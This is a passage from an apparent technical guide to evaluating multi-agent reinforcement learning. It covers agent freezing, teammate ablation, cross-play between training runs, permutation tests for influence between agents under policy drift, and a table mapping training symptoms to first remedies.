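| Replace agent 2 with a coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Replace agent 2 with its counterpart from the other run | 0 | 0 |

Freezing one agent and retraining the other shows whether training stopped too early. If both agents were still choosing at random, retraining agent 2 would teach it to pour milk and raise the reward from 1 to 1.5. Retraining improves neither pair in the table because both are at an equilibrium, including the one with the lower reward. In a competitive game, the same test shows how easy the frozen agent is to exploit.

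Replacing a teammate with a random or idle one measures what that teammate contributes. If a warehouse delivers just as much with one robot parked, that robot was doing nothing useful. Team averages can hide this kind of problem. In a task-allocation game, Cardei and colleagues found 121 comparisons in which two methods' returns differed by at most 1%. In 31 of them, agents using one method chose the same task as a teammate at least twice as often as agents using the other method. A low rate of conflict can also be misleading. In the small warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, but they delivered almost nothing.

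Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, reveals arbitrary conventions. In the breakfast example, swapping partners between the two pairs drops both to 0, although each original pair works perfectly. Suppose seven of ten runs settle on cereal with milk, which earns 3, and three on pickles with vodka, which earns 1. The original pairs average 2.4. Of the 90 possible pairs across runs, 42 earn 3, six earn 1 and 42 earn 0, for an average of 1.47. Those 90 results come from only ten runs, so a confidence interval should be based on resampling runs, not pairs.

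A low cross-play score is a serious problem for an agent that will work with partners it wasn't trained with, but it doesn't matter for a fleet that a company trains and deploys together. A high score may only mean that the task has one obvious solution, so a useful test needs a task with at least two good conventions.

### Testing whether agents influence each other

Researchers sometimes claim that agents have learned to respond to each other, on the evidence that one agent's actions help predict another's. A common measure is transfer entropy, $I(X_{t+1}; Y_t \mid X_t)$, which is the information that agent $Y$'s current action gives about agent $X$'s next action beyond what $X$'s own current action gives. To check whether chance could explain the value, researchers shuffle $Y$'s actions many times and see whether the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.

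This test fails while policies are changing. Suppose two agents in separate games each choose an action 50% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second, for an average of 30%. When agent 1 chooses the action, training is probably still in its first half, so agent 2 chooses it 43% of the time. Shuffling agent 1's actions over the whole run lowers this to 30%, so the test wrongly indicates influence between agents that cannot affect each other.

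*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measured the error with Q-learners from separate runs, in one game about contributing to a public good and another about avoiding congestion. The table shows how often the test found influence among 2,000 pairs per game. A correct test would find it in about 5% of pairs.

| Procedure | Public good | Congestion |
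|---|---|---|
| Shuffle over the whole run | 100% | 99.95% |
| Leave out the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Adjust for training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks works because policies change little inside each block. In the two-agent example, shuffling separately within each half would leave the 43% unchanged, so the real data would no longer look unusual. The method could also still find real links. When the experimenters added an artificial link of moderate strength to the public-good data, shuffling within blocks detected the link in 82.5% of cases, compared with 58% for adjusting for training time.

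It does not fully solve the problem. With four learners in the public-good game, its false-positive rate rose to 9.8%, and it can miss a real influence that builds slowly over training. Anyone making such a claim can check their test by running it on agents from separate runs, where every positive result is false. Tessera and colleagues avoided the drift from training by testing only policies that had finished learning.

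### From symptom to first remedy

The causes below are first guesses. Several of these symptoms can appear by chance, so repeating the run with new seeds should come before changing the algorithm.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent improves only when its partners are frozen | Partners change faster than it can learn | Tighten PPO's clip range and take fewer gradient steps per batch |
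| Value errors have opposite signs on old and new replayed samples | The buffer describes partners' past behaviour | Add a fingerprint or shorten the buffer |
| MADDPG's critic is accurate but its actors choose badly | The actor update uses partners' old actions | Recompute all actions with the current actors |
| Results with a centralised critic vary widely between seeds | Noise from partners' actions and observations | Use larger batches |
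| Agents stop gathering information too early | The critic sees the state but not the histories | Give the critic both |
| Every run settles on the same safe, mediocre outcome | A shadowed equilibrium | Try hysteretic or lenient learning, and coordinate exploration |
| Returns are flat but a new opponent wins easily | Policies are cycling or fit only their training opponents | Train against a population of frozen opponents |
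| Agents do well together but fail in cross-play | Arbitrary conventions | Train with partners from several runs |
| Robots rarely collide and rarely deliver | Inactivity | Measure each robot's contribution, then check rewards and exploration |
| Agents still win with their observations removed | The task rewards a fixed script | Randomise starting positions and teams |
| An influence test flags agents that never met | Their policies drifted over the same period | Shuffle within blocks of training time |
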